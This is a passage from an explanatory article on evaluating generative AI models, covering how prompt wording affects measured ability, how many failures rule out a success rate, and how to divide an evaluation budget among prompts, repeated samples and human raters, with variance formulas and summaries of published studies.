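Davis also tried some of the questions with the original prompt. The model again replied "yo be real" to the questions that had drawn that reply before, and it gave wrong answers to those it had answered with "I don't know". Davis tried only two wordings, but the model failed with both, including the one he had changed to help it.

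Davis listed every example, so readers can see the successes as well as the failures. He says his companion list, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, is somewhat cherry-picked for failure and leaves out about ten correct answers about one story. The failures in it are real, but readers can't tell from them how often the model failed.

### What does a prompt measure?

The blogger nostalgebraist agreed that prompts can hide what a model knows, but thought this also weakened the case made by GPT-3's enthusiasts. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021), as the post is signed, divides their argument into four claims:

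1. Developers will keep making models better at predicting text by adding data and computing power.
2. This improvement could continue until no predictable pattern in text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Realistic increases in size make models more intelligent quickly enough to matter.

The post accepts the first three claims and disputes the fourth. Enthusiasts supported that claim by pointing out that GPT-3 seemed more intelligent than the smaller GPT-2, but much of the evidence came from prompts. According to nost, a prompt tests both whether a model can work out which task the user wants and whether it can do that task. A larger model may score higher because it is better at recognising the task.

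GPT-3's developers found that it translated French to English better when the prompt included examples. Experiments by the blogger janus suggested that without examples the model often didn't attempt a translation, and might instead produce another French phrase. Probably GPT-3 could already translate, and the examples made it clear that the user wanted a translation. A low score without examples was therefore poor evidence that GPT-3 couldn't translate, and a higher score with examples was poor evidence that it had learned to.

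nost also objects to searching for a prompt by hand. A person who keeps improving a prompt draws on their own knowledge of language and the task, so the test measures the person and the model together. If the person works harder on prompts for the larger model, the comparison between models is biased as well.

The post's preferred alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the task. This shows the model what to do, so a failure afterwards is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability. nost doubts that the extra training might create the ability instead of revealing it, because researchers had obtained similar gains by adjusting only a small set of a model's internal numbers.

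The case for fine-tuning rested on a comparison between GPT-3 and BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. With prompts, GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large on most of the benchmark tasks its developers used. nost concluded that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompted scores showed, or its extra size had added little. In the original draft, nost wrote that nobody knew which, but in a November 2021 correction acknowledged that researchers had already published a fairer way to test models like GPT-3.

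Gwern measured progress by counting how many outputs a person had to read to find one worth showing. The number fell from 50–100 poems for a version of GPT-2 to about five for GPT-3. In reply, nost said that such a ratio doesn't explain the failures. A student who gets half the questions right on a mathematics test may have learned half the material, or may know all of it but make random mistakes or stumble over certain phrases.

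### Deciding what would count as evidence

Gwern was right that samples from one prompt don't show how well another would work. Ten thousand failed images for "a red cube on top of a blue cube" would put the success rate p below 0.03% for those words at those settings. A longer description might still work, just as rewriting helped with Hu and colleagues' very hard prompts.

An evaluator can draw a conclusion about untested wordings by picking wordings at random from a defined collection and drawing one sample for each. The rule of three then applies to the average success rate over the whole collection. Fifty-nine failures would put that average below about 5%. A few wordings might still work every time, and the result does not apply to wordings outside the collection.

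Gwern's argument has a problem, because there is always another prompt to try. No number of failures can disprove the claim that some prompt would work, unless the person making it limits the search. Without limits, the claim can also be trivially true. For example, a prompt might contain a complete proof and ask the model to copy it. A language model that can choose any piece of text at each step, as it can at temperature 1 with no further restrictions, also has some chance, however small, of producing any given answer.

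To make a claim that evidence could contradict, the evaluator should first decide on the smallest p that matters. This depends on how many attempts people will make in practice. If they will make N attempts, and a chance r of at least one success would be enough to matter, then the smallest p that matters is

1 − (1 − r)^(1/N).

A designer who looks through ten images has an even chance of finding a usable one if p, the chance that any one image is usable, is about 7%. An evaluator can rule out a p that high by drawing 44 images that all fail. At the prices Otani and colleagues paid, three ratings for each of the 44 images would cost less than $7.

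Safety testing can require many more samples. Suppose people may try 1,000 times to make a model produce something dangerous, and the evaluator wants the chance of even one success to be below 10%. The smallest p that matters is then about 0.01%, and ruling it out takes about 28,400 failures. The evaluator therefore needs about 28 samples for each attempt people may make.

The evaluator also needs to report how many prompt wordings people tried, who wrote them, how long they spent, which settings they used, and how much help a prompt could give the model. The search for prompts should match the intended use. If most users will type one ordinary sentence, the objection in MIT Technology Review is decisive, because a wording they would never find doesn't help them. If skilled people will spend days looking for a wording that works, the evaluator needs skilled people to do the same.

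For the cubes, the evaluator might plan to test 20 wordings with 59 images each and to claim a failure only if none of the 1,180 images is correct. If all fail, the evaluator can report with 95% confidence that p is below 5% for each of these wordings at the chosen settings. Someone who still believes that the model can draw the cubes can propose another wording. The evaluator should test that wording on new images, because a long search can easily turn up an apparent success that is due to luck or a grading mistake.

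## Dividing a budget between prompts and repeated samples

An evaluator needs many prompts to learn how often an image model succeeds in general, and not only on the cubes. A budget of 500 graded images could cover one image for each of 500 prompts, or five images for each of 100. Both plans estimate the same average success rate, but the estimate from 500 prompts is usually much more precise.

### Two sources of variation

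Suppose the evaluator picks N prompts at random from a large collection and draws R samples for each. The model's success rate on a prompt, p, may differ from its average over the collection because some prompts are harder than others. The between-prompt variance, V_b, measures how much p varies across prompts.

The observed rate also depends on luck in the R samples, which has a variance of p(1 − p)/R on a single prompt. The within-prompt variance, V_w, is the average of p(1 − p) over all prompts, so luck adds V_w/R on average. The observed rate on a randomly chosen prompt therefore has a variance of V_b + V_w/R. Averaging over N independently chosen prompts divides this by N, so the variance of the final score is

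(V_b + V_w/R) / N.

Adding prompts reduces the whole expression, but adding samples per prompt reduces only V_w/R. The evaluator learns a lot about how well the model draws the cubes from a hundred images of them, but nothing about whether they are harder to draw than other subjects.

For yes/no grades, V_b and V_w add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average success rate. If a model succeeds half the time overall, the sum is 0.25. A model that always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the rest has V_b = 0.25 and V_w = 0, so repeated samples are useless. If the model has a 0.5 probability of success on every prompt, V_b is 0 and V_w is 0.25, and a repeated sample is worth as much as a new prompt.

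Real models fall between these extremes. The table shows a model that succeeds 60% of the time, with V_b = 0.19 and V_w = 0.05. The margin of error is half the width of a 95% interval.

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total samples | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±8.8 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | ±8.5 points |
| 250 | 2 | 500 | ±5.7 points |
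| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.3 points |

Drawing four extra samples for each of 100 prompts reduces the margin of error by less than a point, while using those 400 samples on new prompts, one per prompt, cuts it by more than half.

When only the total number of samples is limited, one sample per prompt is always the best plan for estimating the average. With a fixed total of T = NR samples, the variance of the estimate is (R × V_b + V_w) / T, which grows with R whenever prompts differ at all. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, used this result to test whether harmless changes to code, such as renamed variables, make AI systems worse at repairing software. For each of 54 repair tasks, a program generated 20 altered versions of the code, and each system tried each version once. The noise from single attempts averages out over the versions and doesn't bias the result.

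### When prompts cost money

New prompts are rarely free. Someone has to write the prompt and its rubric, and perhaps test both in a pilot. Let c_p be the cost of preparing one prompt, and c_g the cost of generating and grading one sample. A budget B then pays for N = B / (c_p + R × c_g) prompts, and the variance becomes

(V_b + V_w/R)(c_p + R × c_g) / B.

When this is multiplied out, only two terms depend on R. One is R × V_b × c_g, which grows with R because extra samples use up money for prompts. The other is V_w × c_p / R, which shrinks. The product of these two terms is the same for every R, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting them equal gives the best number of samples per prompt:

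R* = √(V_w × c_p / (V_b × c_g)).

Suppose a prompt and its rubric cost $20 and V_w/V_b is 0.28. If people grade the samples at $2 each, R* is √(0.28 × 10), or about 1.7. With automatic grading at 2 cents a sample, R* is √(0.28 × 1,000), or about 17. These results are only illustrative, because the ratio of 0.28 comes from programming problems and may be quite wrong for images.

The next table shows what $2,000 buys at these prices and how much wider the interval is than it would be with the best whole number of samples.

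| Samples per prompt | Prompts at $2 per sample | Extra width | Prompts at 2 cents per sample | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1.5% | 99 | 11% |
| 2 | 83 | none | 99 | 5% |
| 5 | 66 | 8% | 99 | 1% |
| 17 | 37 | 42% | 98 | none |

When samples cost 2 cents each, an evaluator can draw 17 per prompt and give up only one prompt. At $2 each, drawing 17 would mean giving up more than half the prompts. But small departures from R* hardly matter, so the evaluator needs only a rough idea of the costs and variances.

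With a ratio of 0.28, the formula gives R* = 1 when a prompt costs about 3.6 times as much as a sample. But each prompt must get a whole number of samples, and two are better than one only if a prompt costs more than about seven times as much as a sample.

### A test on programming problems

The ratio of 0.28 comes from Zhou and colleagues, who measured both variances on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They tested 16 language models with two prompt templates, one detailed and one minimal, and ran each model five times on each problem with each template. They graded all 15,840 programs with LeetCode's tests.

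With the detailed template, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, on average over the models. Repetition can improve the estimate for a problem only if its results vary, so it had little to work on. Relative to a single run, unlimited repetition can reduce the variance of the score by at most a factor of

1 + V_w/V_b.

The median of this factor was 1.34. The width of an interval depends on the square root of the variance, so even unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Across models, this maximum reduction ranged from 2% to 23%. The pooled figures exclude two of the 16 models because their settings were inconsistent or outside the researchers' control.

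The median factor of 1.34 implies a V_w/V_b ratio of 0.34 rather than 0.28. Zhou and colleagues got 0.28 by dividing the median V_w by the median V_b, and 0.34 by calculating the ratio for each model and taking the median. Using 0.34 in the example above barely changes the result, giving an R* of 1.8 or 18.

Repetition may help more with stronger models. Among the 14 models in the pooled figures, the three highest-scoring models had ratios between 0.51 and 0.71. They solved most problems every time, which left less variation between problems.

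#### What counts as one observation?

Five runs on each of 99 problems produce 495 results per model. Calculating an interval as if these were 495 independent observations overstates how much information they contain. Five runs on the same problem usually have the same outcome, so they provide much less information than runs on five different problems.

Pooling R runs per problem understates the variance of the score by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between problems, V_b / (V_b + V_w). The median ρ was 0.744, so the factor is about 4 for five runs. The 495 results therefore gave about as much information as 124 independent ones, and the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been.

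A clustered interval avoids this mistake by treating each problem, with all its runs, as one observation. A computer draws 99 problems at random from the original 99, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the score from the runs on those problems, then repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these scores. Zhou and colleagues also redrew the runs within each chosen problem, which made little difference.

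In simulated data with a known true average, pooled intervals that should have contained that average 95% of the time did so only 60% to 72% of the time. Clustered intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Pooling makes the opposite error if the evaluator cares only about these 99 problems. The choice of problems then adds no uncertainty, because there are no other problems to generalise to. The only remaining variance is V_w/(NR), but the pooled interval also counts lasting differences in difficulty as luck. For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, the three intervals had these widths:

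| Interval | Width |
|---|---|
| Clustered, for new problems of the same kind | 18.2 points |
| Pooled | 8.6 points |
| For these 99 problems only | 4.1 points |

For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

In the clustered analysis, Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the next one down in the ranking, using the same randomly drawn problems for both, and couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level. GPT-4.1, for example, scored only 0.6 points more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, but it came first in only 57% of the redrawn datasets. They didn't correct for making 15 comparisons, and a correction would have left even fewer pairs separated.

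More runs wouldn't have helped much. To halve the intervals, Zhou and colleagues would have needed about 400 problems.

#### Limits of the study

The models ran at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. Evaluators often use 0.6 to 1.0 when they want varied attempts, and V_w would probably be larger at those temperatures. Many of the problems were also either very easy or nearly impossible for a given model, and a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher V_w.

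An automatic test suite gave all the verdicts. It can accept a wrong program, and a slow program may pass once and fail the next time, but personal taste doesn't affect its verdicts. Human graders add variance of their own, which the next section covers.

Zhou and colleagues took the newest free problems rather than a random sample from a larger collection, so the clustered interval applies to other problems only if they resemble these 99.

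### The ratio depends on the task

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured similar kinds of variance for open-ended conversations, with five language models both answering and grading. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions, the variance between repeated answers was at most 0.27 times the variance between questions, and was too small to detect for two of the models. On MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions with 50 different patients, the ratio ranged from about 0.4 to 2.9.

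Repetition looks more useful on MindEval because the patients differ but are all judged by the same criteria, so the sessions are similar in difficulty. At a ratio of 2.9, the best number of samples in the example with human graders rises from 1.7 to 5.4. However, both variances were small on MindEval, so the ratios are imprecise.

The ratio can vary within a single task, depending on which quality is graded. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling explained 11%. For fluency, meaning how much the model produced, the prompt explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%. The ratio of sampling variance to prompt variance was therefore about 0.3 for originality and about 8 for fluency. The prompts in this study included different ways of steering a model, such as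 giving it a persona, so the figures correspond only loosely to V_w and V_b.

There is less evidence for images. *WISE* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether image models can apply general knowledge, ran several models with five seeds each and found narrow intervals and stable rankings. A language model graded the images. The intervals measure only the variation between seeds, so they don't show whether the ranking would hold for another set of prompts.

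In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021), two people looked at sets of nine images that differed only in seed and often marked some as clearly better or worse than the rest. Their agreement was only 0.13, so some of the differences they marked probably reflect the raters rather than the images. No study cited here measures V_w/V_b for human grades of current image models, so an evaluator should estimate it in a pilot.

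Comparing two models on the same prompts also makes repeated sampling more valuable. A hard prompt lowers both models' scores, so much of its effect cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Random variation between samples doesn't cancel, because each model's outputs vary independently. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) concludes that such paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

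Suppose two models each have V_b = 0.18 and V_w = 0.05, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across prompts. The difference between their success probabilities then has a variance across prompts of 2 × 0.18 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.036. The within-prompt variances add up to 0.10, so the ratio of within-prompt to between-prompt variance rises from 0.28 to 2.8. Each repetition now costs $4, because both models need a new sample. If each prompt costs $20, R* is about 3.7.

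### When repeated samples are worth it anyway

One sample per prompt works well for estimating an average over a large supply of cheap prompts. In several common situations, it is better to draw more samples per prompt.

#### The prompts are fixed

A company may care about 100 particular prompts that its customers use every day. Once each prompt has one sample, there are no new prompts to add, so drawing more samples per prompt is the only way to reduce the remaining variance, V_w/(NR). With V_w = 0.05, the margin of error is ±4.4 points with one sample per prompt and ±2.0 with five, but the result applies only to those 100 prompts.

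In one experiment, Mahmud and colleagues ran the system once on each altered version of the code, because a program could generate as many versions as they wanted. Each task had only one original version, so they ran the system on it 20 times for comparison. They treated the 54 tasks as fixed, so their intervals don't show how the results would vary with other tasks.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed number of calls to a language model on a large benchmark where differences between test items explained about 80% of the variance. Running each item three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan guided by the measured variances. This roughly matches the formula, since using a third as many items multiplies the error from differences between items by √3, or about 1.7. Running each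 item once worked well until no new items were left, and then the error stopped falling. At that point, the guided plan switched to running the same items with different wordings.

#### Each prompt needs its own verdict

Images of other subjects don't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can draw the cubes. The evaluator needs enough samples from that one prompt, as in the tables for runs of failures. Some pass rules also require repetition, such as a rule that the model must succeed ten times in a row.

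Estimating an average score across prompts takes far fewer samples per prompt than judging each prompt separately. In Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, altering the code lowered the average success rate by up to 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, software and benchmark. For a single task, 20 attempts on the original and 20 on altered versions could detect only changes of about 25 points or more. Of 432 such comparisons, 14 showed a significant change, which is no more than chance might produce. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that alterations sometimes lower success rates, but weak evidence about which tasks they affect.

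An evaluator can draw more samples for some prompts than for others, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) proposes choosing during the run which prompts to sample again.

#### The evaluator doesn't know V_w

With one sample per prompt, each prompt's observed success rate is either 0% or 100%. If the model succeeds on half the prompts, it might always succeed on those and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 50% chance on every prompt. The evaluator can't distinguish these cases, and so can't tell how much repeated sampling would help.

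Two samples per prompt are enough to separate the within-prompt variance, V_w, from the between-prompt variance, V_b. Two samples from a prompt with success rate p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so V_w is half the share of prompts on which the samples disagree. Suppose a pilot uses 100 prompts, the overall success rate is 60%, and the two samples disagree on 12 prompts. Then V_w is about 0.06. The two variances add up to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so V_b is about 0.18 and V_w/V_b is about one third. If each prompt costs $20 and each sample costs $2, the optimal number of samples per prompt, R*, is about 1.8.

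This estimate is rough, because 12 disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 20%, or an R* between 1.3 and 2.7. But the evaluator would probably choose two samples, or at most three, anywhere in that range.

Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. To test this, they estimated the ratio from two runs on half the problems and compared it with results on the other half. The estimate was off by about 0.26 on average, a large error when the median ratio was 0.34. With all five runs, the average error was still 0.16 because the two halves contained different problems.

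An evaluator who only wants an interval for new prompts doesn't need to estimate V_w separately. Redrawing whole prompts at random works even with one sample per prompt, because the differences between the prompts' results already include both kinds of variance.

Repeats can also justify a narrower interval. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs per model between covering different programming tasks and repeating some of them. It used disagreements between repeats to bound the possible error in the score, so it could report a narrower interval when repeats rarely disagreed. For 15 of 16 model configurations, its intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing tasks and runs uniformly at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

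### How many prompts are enough?

Otani and colleagues studied this question using human ratings of images. They took 1,000 captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs with descriptions, and generated one image per caption with each of four models: LAFITE, GLIDE, CogView2 and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three people rated each image from 1 to 5 for realism and for how well it matched the caption. The captions already existed and the ratings cost money, so drawing one image per caption from each model was a sensible design.

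To see what a smaller test would have found, the researchers repeatedly picked a random subset of the images and recalculated the average scores. They did this 500 times for each subset size and recorded the range containing the middle 90% of the averages. With few prompts, the ranges for different models overlapped heavily, so the ranking could change by chance. Consistent conclusions about the four models required more than 100 prompts. Many of the papers in the researchers' survey used fewer than 100 images per model.

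Elsewhere in the paper, Otani and colleagues say that a stable ranking needs more than 500 samples. They don't explain why the two figures differ, but the number needed may depend on which models have to be separated. The closest two models differed by 0.37 points in realism and by only 0.18 in how well images matched their captions. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so separating models that are half as far apart takes about four times as many.

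Their method may also overstate the number needed for a direct comparison. Two models' ranges can overlap even when one model nearly always scores higher on the same set of prompts, because a hard set lowers both scores.

The experiment supports using more prompts than was common at the time, but it can't show how many images to draw for each. It used only one image per prompt, so we can't tell how much of the variation came from the prompts and how much from chance differences in the images or raters.

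The number of prompts needed to compare models varies between tests. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, cutting the set to 74 concepts left every comparison between models unchanged. Otani and colleagues also tested their four models on 1,337 prompts from PartiPrompts, a set written for testing image models, and found no significant difference between LAFITE, GLIDE and CogView2 in how well the images matched the text. Their average scores were 3.48, 3.38 and 3.49.

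## How many people should grade each output

If three people rate each image, as in the test by Otani and colleagues, 1,200 ratings cover 400 images; if one person does, they cover 1,200. One rating per image usually gives a more precise average score for a model, but several ratings give a more reliable grade for each image.

### Rater disagreement and the average score

Suppose 70% of all possible raters would pass an image of the cubes and 30% would fail it. One randomly chosen rater's grade then has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The rater variance, V_r, is the average of this variance over all images. It is 0 if raters always agree and 0.25 if every image splits them evenly. The within-prompt variance, V_w, now measures only how much the share of raters who would pass an image varies between images for the same prompt.

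If K raters grade each of R samples for each of N prompts, the variance of the average score is

(V_b + (V_w + V_r/K)/R) / N.

Adding raters reduces only the V_r term, while adding samples reduces both V_r and V_w. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,200 ratings when a model passes 60% of the time, with V_b = 0.14, V_w = 0.05 and V_r = 0.05.

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Raters per image | Margin of error |
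|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | ±2.8 points |
| 600 | 1 | 2 | ±3.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 3 | ±4.5 points |
| 400 | 3 | 1 | ±4.1 points |

Even an evaluator who has only 400 prompts does better to draw three images for each and have one person grade each image. A second rater for the same image makes sense only if a new image costs a lot. If generating a sample costs c_s and one rating costs c_r, the best number of raters per sample is

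K* = √(V_r × c_s / (V_w × c_r)).

With the variances in the table, if an image costs 2 cents and a rating costs 5 cents, K* is 0.6, so one rater is enough. If a long software task costs $200 to run and $20 to grade, K* is about 3.

One grade per image isn't enough to estimate V_r, so it helps to have a second person grade a random share of the images. These pairs of grades give V_r in the same way that pairs of samples give V_w. If the two raters disagree on 10% of the images they both graded, V_r is about 0.05.

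### When raters' errors are not independent

The formula treats raters' deviations on different images as independent, as if a different person graded each image. In practice, a few people often grade hundreds of images each, and a strict rater tends to be strict on all of them.

Suppose raters' personal pass rates for the same set of images have a standard deviation of 5 points. If three raters share the work equally, differences in their strictness cause a typical error of 5/√3 = 2.9 points in the average score, however many images they grade. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, variation between prompts and samples together caused a typical error of only 2.2 points. Only adding raters reduces the error from strictness, so the evaluator should divide the images among many people.

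If the same people grade two models, their strictness affects both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. The formulas in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reflect this by leaving general differences between raters out of the error for a ranking but including them in the error for an absolute score.

Raters can also be equally strict and still disagree. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), three people scored each aspect of the models' work. Differences in strictness between raters had a variance of 0.0014, compared with 2.80 for everything else. The paper concludes that the raters were highly consistent, but the 2.80 would include any disagreements about individual programs.

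When raters share a mistake, adding more of them can make a majority vote worse. If 60% of people would wrongly pass an image, a majority of three raters gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 79% of the time. Raters could also share a mistake because they saw the same outside information. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image models, three people rated each image without seeing one another's scores, but all three could see evidence from an automatic judge. They gave identical scores in 57% of cases, and it's unclear how many of those matches were due to the judge's evidence.

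### The reliability of several averaged grades

An evaluator who needs a good score for each image can calculate how much extra raters help. Reliability, again measured by the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the images. If one rater's scores have reliability ρ, the average of K raters has reliability

Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910. It holds because averaging the grades of K raters divides the variance from rater error by K and leaves the variance from real differences unchanged. For example, if ρ = 0.5, real differences and rater error each account for half the variance. Averaging three raters' grades cuts the error variance to a third, so the reliability becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 0.75.

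| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Fifteen raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) checked the formula on 353 word pairs. In each of two rounds, people recruited online rated how similar the words in each pair were, giving 13 ratings per pair. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574. Averages of 13 ratings agreed with an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from 0.574. They also found that a value of ρ calculated from only two ratings per pair predicted the results well for every number of raters up to 13. An evaluator can therefore use a small pilot with two raters to estimate how many are needed.

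The formula applies to averages of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes/no grades. They recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings as well as that of the average, because the average can be reliable even when the grading process is poor.

Reliability can be low even when raters disagree little. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applied an equivalent formula to the scores of whole models and found a reliability of only 0.60 for safety calibration. The paper attributes this to nearly all the models scoring close to the maximum, which left few real differences to detect.

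### One rating on more documents

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a second rating is worth its cost when the aim is to rank models. The study used 181 English documents, translated into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Each count includes a human translation as one system. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score.

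The researchers then simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings. They compared one rating per translation on n documents with two ratings per translation on n/2 documents, so both designs used the same number of ratings. For each design, they measured how often a second simulated study matched the direction of every significant difference in the first. Single ratings on more documents consistently gave more stable rankings.

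The variance formula predicts this result, since a second rating reduces only V_r. The experiment had only three ratings available per translation, and its only comparison was between using one and using two. Riley and colleagues also warn that the result may not hold for less experienced raters, or when the goal is to measure the quality of a single system rather than rank several.

German rankings were about twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when the researchers assigned translations without restriction. Adjusting each rater's scores to the same average and spread helped most in studies that didn't group translations this way.

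Raters can disagree about single documents and still rank systems similarly overall. Riley and colleagues compared how pairs of raters ranked the systems, using a measure that equals 1 for identical rankings. For Chinese, agreement averaged 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 over all the documents a pair had both rated.

A 2015 study by Graham and colleagues concluded that translations need at least 15 ratings each from untrained online workers. The goal was to score individual segments accurately, usually single sentences, so the result doesn't conflict with using one rating per translation to rank systems.

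### Up to 100 ratings per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommend almost the opposite. They studied models that predict people's ratings, such as how toxic people will find a comment. Such a model does well if its responses resemble the human ones.

Existing datasets have too few ratings per item to test large values of K directly, so Homan and colleagues fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, mainly from two datasets with five ratings per item, and simulated the rest. Model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the simulated people, so it was as good as a model could be. Model B's responses were slightly distorted. The simulated people and both models each gave K responses to each of N items. The researchers kept N × K constant and checked how clearly a statistical test separated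 A from B.

The best division depended on how they scored the models. When the score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the mean human rating, shifting the budget towards as many as 100 responses per item made the test more sensitive. Even with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to find a significant difference. More raters were also better when the score compared the whole distribution of responses. Homan and colleagues concluded that more items were better when they counted wins, the share of items on which A came closer than B.

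The mean absolute error needs many ratings per item because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Suppose people's ratings of each item have a standard deviation of 1 point, as do both models' responses. Model A's true average matches the human average on every item, and model B's is 0.2 points too high. With one response per item from people and from each model, random variation makes up most of the error, so the expected error is 1.13 for A and 1.14 for B. With 100 responses per item from each, it's 0.11 for A and 0.21 for B. If the budget is 10,000 responses from each, the expected gap between the models is about as large as its typical error at one response per item, and more than six times its typical error at 100 per item.

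Riley and colleagues averaged scores without comparing each one to a human average, so a harsh rating of one document could offset a generous rating of another. Similarly, when an evaluator counts how many images of the cubes pass, a harsh grade on one image can offset a generous grade on another.

Homan and colleagues explain the result for wins by noting that small changes in the scores often leave the winner unchanged. If A's error on an item moves from 0.10 to 0.11 while B's stays at 0.12, A still wins. But counting wins doesn't always favour more items. In the example above, A wins 50.4% of items with one response each and 75% with 100, so using more responses again gives a much clearer result.

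The study's design also can't isolate how many human raters are necessary, because K was both the number of responses from each model and the number of human ratings. Some of the benefit of a larger K came from sampling the models more often.

### Is disagreement noise?

If two people disagree about whether an image shows two cubes or three, one of them has probably made a mistake, but people who disagree about whether a comment is offensive may all be reporting their opinions accurately. When 30% of people find a comment offensive, an evaluator can't learn that share from a single rating or a majority vote. Estimating the share for each comment requires many raters per comment, even if none of them makes a mistake.

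Ratings often contain both kinds of disagreement. The statistical model in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates real differences in how people interpret an item from rater error and from the effect of making people choose one answer when they consider several acceptable. When raters disagree because the rubric is unclear, as with the purple tint on the blue cube, rewording the rubric may cost less than adding raters.

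Evaluators can also raise agreement by dropping the prompts that raters disagree on, but this changes what the test measures. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) found that raters' judgements varied on subjective prompts such as "a futuristic sculpture". Keeping only prompts with less disagreement made the results of different rating methods more alike, but it also removed some potentially meaningful prompts.

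### Following each rater from item to item

Homan and colleagues assumed that responses to different items were independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They drew from real ratings in datasets that identify each rater. In one dataset, DICES, 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations.

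The researchers again simulated a good model and a worse one, whose responses they altered at random. In one version, they drew new raters for each conversation. In the other, they drew one group of raters and used its ratings for every conversation, which preserved each person's habits. The table shows the smallest total number of ratings, N × K, that gave a significant result when they altered 20% of the worse model's responses.

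| Score | New raters for each conversation | Same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Wins | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| F1 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Accuracy | 25,000 | more than 50,000 |

A test that ignores raters' habits therefore makes a result look more certain than it is. The effect also appeared in a dataset of comments rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When Pandita and colleagues altered 30% of the responses, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 once the simulation kept the batches together. They tested no budgets between 250 and 500 or between 1,000 and 2,500, so the real increase could be from about twofold to tenfold.

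The follow-up gives little support to the idea that more items are better when counting wins. On DICES, counting wins worked best with 100 raters per conversation, the largest number tested. On the toxicity data, the best number was between 3 and 10, but those comments had about five ratings each, and drawing 100 ratings from five people mostly repeats the same opinions. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results looked more like those for the toxicity data.

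With 100 raters per conversation, the 2,500 ratings needed for mean absolute error covered only 25 conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the altered responses were spread at random, which made the worse model about equally bad on every conversation. A real model may fail badly on a few kinds of prompt and do well on the rest, and a test with 25 prompts could easily miss this. Riley and colleagues' experiment is the better guide for comparing models' average scores because it used real translation systems and so included such differences.

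### What evaluators do in practice

Three raters per image is a common choice. *TerraVis* (2026), which tests whether generated images are consistent with the real world, used three and describes this as similar to common practice. It paid about 8 cents per rating, or about $1,080 for 13,500 ratings. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.69 on one set of prompts and 0.51 on another. If we treat these as the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of about 0.87 on the first set and 0.76 on the second.

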